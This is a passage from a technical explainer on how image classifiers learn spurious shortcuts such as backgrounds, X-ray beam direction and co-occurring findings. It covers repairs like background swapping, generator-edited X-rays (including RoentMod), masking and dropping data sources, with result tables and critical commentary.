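$$x = m \odot f + (1 - m) \odot b.$$

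Each network can receive a different class, which produces images such as a mushroom with the texture of a barrel and the sea background of a grey whale. Sauer and Geiger trained classifiers on both real and generated images.

They first tested this on handwritten digits whose colours or textures were correlated with the label in training but random in the test images. On the hardest version, adding generated images with new combinations of features raised accuracy from 10.1% (chance level) to 85.7%. Adding generated images without new combinations only raised it to 10.4%, so the gain came from the new combinations and not from having more images.

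The gain on photographs was much smaller. One test set shows objects on backgrounds taken from their own class, and another shows the same kind of objects on random backgrounds. The difference in accuracy between these test sets measures how much a classifier depends on the background.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Background from the same class | Random background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
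| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| ImageNet and generated images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |
| real objects on random backgrounds | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |

The difference in accuracy between matching and random backgrounds fell by 4.0 points, but only 1.2 of those points came from higher accuracy on random backgrounds. The other 2.8 came from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds. Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining difference to the gap between generated and real images, which Qraitem and colleagues later analysed.

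The method in the last row puts cut-out objects on other real backgrounds, so it needs no generator. It nearly removed the dependence on backgrounds but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 22 points, which Sauer and Geiger think may be due to the smaller training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) applies background swaps to a full training set. People label patches in a few hundred images, and a second network learns from these labels so that a program can swap the backgrounds in the rest. Roder and Schweighofer report that this consistently beat earlier methods and worked even when no training image contradicted the correlation, a case in which group reweighting can't help.

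Pasting leaves edges that a classifier could detect, so it is safer to paste objects onto new backgrounds in every group, including backgrounds of the usual kind. Swapping backgrounds can't help with a cue that is part of the object, such as graffiti on a freight car. It is also hard to apply to medical images, which often have no clear division between object and background.

### Reversing the beam direction of an X-ray

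Xing and colleagues tested whether edited images could repair biased classifiers as well as audit them. Their classifiers predicted fluid around the lungs from X-rays in which the beam direction was correlated with the diagnosis. At the strongest of their ten levels of bias, 81% of the back-to-front films in the training set showed fluid, compared with 0.6% of the front-to-back films. Only 31 of the 5,904 films were front-to-back films that showed fluid. The mildest level also had a small imbalance, with fluid in 17.9% of the back-to-front films and 9.9% of the front-to-back films. This may explain some of the 11% of predictions that changed at that level when the generator reversed the beam direction.

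As a control, they altered the same films without a generator, by mirroring them, shifting them slightly and changing their brightness and contrast. The share of predictions that changed stayed about the same at every level of bias, whereas for the reversed films it rose steadily with bias. So the more biased classifiers weren't just more sensitive to any alteration. The control doesn't show how the classifiers respond to traces of the generator, because the control films were made without one.

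Xing and colleagues added films to the training set with the beam direction reversed and the diagnosis kept. They compared this with duplicating films from the rare groups and with ordinary augmentation, such as cropping, rotation and erasing patches. Each method doubled the training set. The table gives the share of predictions that changed when a generator reversed the beam direction in a test film, and the AUROC on real films.

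| Repair | Changed, mild bias | Changed, medium bias | Changed, strong bias | AUROC, mild bias | AUROC, medium bias | AUROC, strong bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 7.0% | 25.3% | 59.3% | 0.841 | 0.816 | 0.703 |
| duplicated films | 21.4% | 30.7% | 46.8% | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.734 |
| ordinary augmentation | 8.8% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 0.848 | 0.820 | 0.714 |
| reversed films | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.5% | 0.852 | 0.819 | 0.712 |

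Reversed films were the only repair that kept the share of changed predictions close to its level without bias. However, they barely improved the AUROC on real films. At the strongest level of bias, it was 0.712, against 0.703 without any repair, and the standard deviation across the five runs was about 0.04. Duplicating films gave the highest AUROC at that level, but its lead was also within this spread.

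The test films must have been less biased than the most biased training set, because otherwise a classifier that used only the beam direction would have had an AUROC of about 0.96 on them. A classifier that had stopped using the shortcut should presumably have improved on these films, so the lack of improvement can't be explained by the test films having the same bias as the training films.

The rule from the 1,940 example would explain both results. If the classifier follows the beam direction on real films and applies the opposite rule to edited ones, it gives every film and its reversed copy the same answer. It would then get a perfect score in the audit because none of its predictions would change, but it would still use the shortcut on real films.

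Xing and colleagues knew that a classifier could learn to agree with one generator's edits. According to their appendix, they used one version of their generator for the training films and another for the audit, though the main text names the audit's version for both. The two versions use the same basic method and may leave similar traces. The results don't prove that the classifier learned to agree with the edits, since the repair may have removed the shortcut without making the classifier better at recognising fluid. Its accuracy on real front-to-back films with fluid would help show which explanation is right.

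### Adding one disease at a time

The cue can also be another disease. Many X-ray classifiers predict a dozen findings at once and may raise all their predictions for any patient who looks ill. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by adding a single finding to a chest X-ray, then uses images like these for training.

Cooke and colleagues' editor combines RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, with an existing program that alters an image according to a text description. Two radiologists each reviewed 400 of its 800 edited X-rays. They judged 93% of them realistic, and for six findings they saw the requested finding in 89% to 99% of the images. The researchers dropped lung nodules and emphysema, which the radiologists saw in only 70% and 76% of the images meant to show them.

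The edits often changed more than the requested finding. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the films meant to show only edema, and in 35% to 50% of those for each of the other findings. Edema and an enlarged heart often occur together, but a training label of "no enlarged heart" would have been wrong for most of the edema films. Cooke and colleagues therefore used the radiologists' rates as labels, such as 0.92 for an enlarged heart in an edema film. These labels are right on average, though not for each film.

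#### Testing existing classifiers

Cooke and colleagues used an image editor to add each finding to real films that had none, then recorded how much the predictions of four existing classifiers changed. They converted each prediction to a percentile, its rank among the classifier's predictions for a whole collection. In all four classifiers, adding one finding also changed the predictions for the others. Even in Ark+, the least affected, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by 20 to 58 percentile points.

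Some of these changes may be correct, because the editor often enlarged the heart as well. Hernia is less related to edema, so a higher hernia prediction after adding edema is better evidence of a shortcut.

#### Training on the edited films

They then trained a classifier on real X-rays of 20,000 patients from the NIH collection and 136,000 synthetic X-rays. The synthetic X-rays started from images of healthy chests that RoentGen had generated, so none is an altered copy of a real patient's X-ray. The table compares this classifier's AUROC with that of public models. The classifier was not trained on PadChest, a Spanish collection.

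| Finding | NIH, public model trained on NIH | NIH, with edited films | PadChest, public model trained on NIH | PadChest, with edited films | PadChest, public model trained on several collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| edema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 | 0.792 |
| fluid around the lungs | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 | 0.882 |
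| pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 0.744 |
| hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 | 0.958 |
| lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 | 0.900 |

Cooke and colleagues summarise the gains as 3% to 19% in internal tests and 1% to 11% for five of the six findings in external tests. The PadChest gains match the external range if the percentages are read as hundredths of AUROC. The gains on NIH films, 4 to 14 hundredths, don't quite match the internal range.

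Removing shortcuts may not account for all of the gains. The baseline is a model that other researchers trained, so part of the gains could come from differences in training. RoentGen was also trained on another hospital's X-rays, so the images it generated could contain information that was missing from the NIH films. On films from that hospital, the AUROC for hernia rose from 0.66 to 0.88.

On PadChest, the model trained on several collections did better than the model trained with edited films for every finding except edema, although its training data may have included PadChest films. But its predictions changed more than those of the NIH-only model when the editor added an unrelated finding. Training on more real data from more hospitals can therefore raise accuracy without removing a shortcut.

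After training on edited films, the classifier responded much less to unrelated findings. This test used the same editor as the training, a weakness that Xing and colleagues tried to avoid. The classifier also tended to miss a finding when another was present. Cooke and colleagues call this a slight "reverse" shortcut and attribute it to a new spurious cue in the synthetic films, each of which shows a single requested finding. They suggest putting several findings in one film to prevent this.

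### Repairs that need no generated images

Developers can also collect more real images for the rare groups. In the invented archive, 1% of films show pneumonia without the marker, so finding 480 more at random would take about 48,000 new films. A targeted search would be faster but requires someone to label the cue.

There is some evidence that balanced real data helps. In tests by Weng and colleagues, classifiers trained on balanced images had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.22 higher than those trained on data where every positive image contained the cue. Qraitem and colleagues found that their synthetic stage raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points for Group DRO but only 4 for DFR, which already uses a small balanced set of real images.

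New images need to come from the same source as the old ones. If developers fill the small groups with films from a second hospital, the classifier can follow the marker in films from the first hospital and do the opposite in films from the second. It would again get 1,940 of 1,960 right, even though no generator was used.

Discarding images from the large groups also balances the archive, but only 40 of the 1,000 films would remain.

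#### Covering the cue

If a marker always sits in the same corner, developers can crop or cover that corner in every film. This takes little effort and needs neither a generator nor cue labels. They have to treat all films the same way, because a classifier can learn a black box that appears only on films that had a marker as easily as it can learn the marker.

Masking works less well for a pacemaker, because a mask in the shape of the device still reveals that the patient has one. Masking can't remove a colour cast, but a program can give every image a random tint during training. The classifier then can't rely on colour, even when colour is relevant to the diagnosis. If the program also changes brightness, the classifier can't rely on the darkness of a melanoma either.

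*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) uses masks to make two kinds of edited images. Images with the background removed keep their label, while images with the object removed get a different one. The images without objects teach the classifier, for example, that grass alone is not a cow.

Covering part of an image removes only a cue that someone has already found. For example, a COVID-19 classifier trained on X-rays with the side markers covered could still have used the position of the shoulders. SpuFix, which corrects ImageNet classifiers without retraining, has the same limit.

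#### Dropping a source

Dropping a source removes all its cues at once, including those nobody has noticed. But in the mixed COVID-19 dataset, all the positive films came from publications and websites, so dropping those would leave no positive films.

Developers could remove beam direction as a cue in the Spanish COVID-19 dataset by keeping only the films taken back to front. About 91,700 of the 96,270 negative films would remain, but only about 670 of the 1,596 positive ones. Most of the discarded positive films would probably show patients too ill to stand. The developers would have no evidence that the classifier works for those patients, so they would need to restrict its use to patients who can stand or train a second classifier for bedside films.
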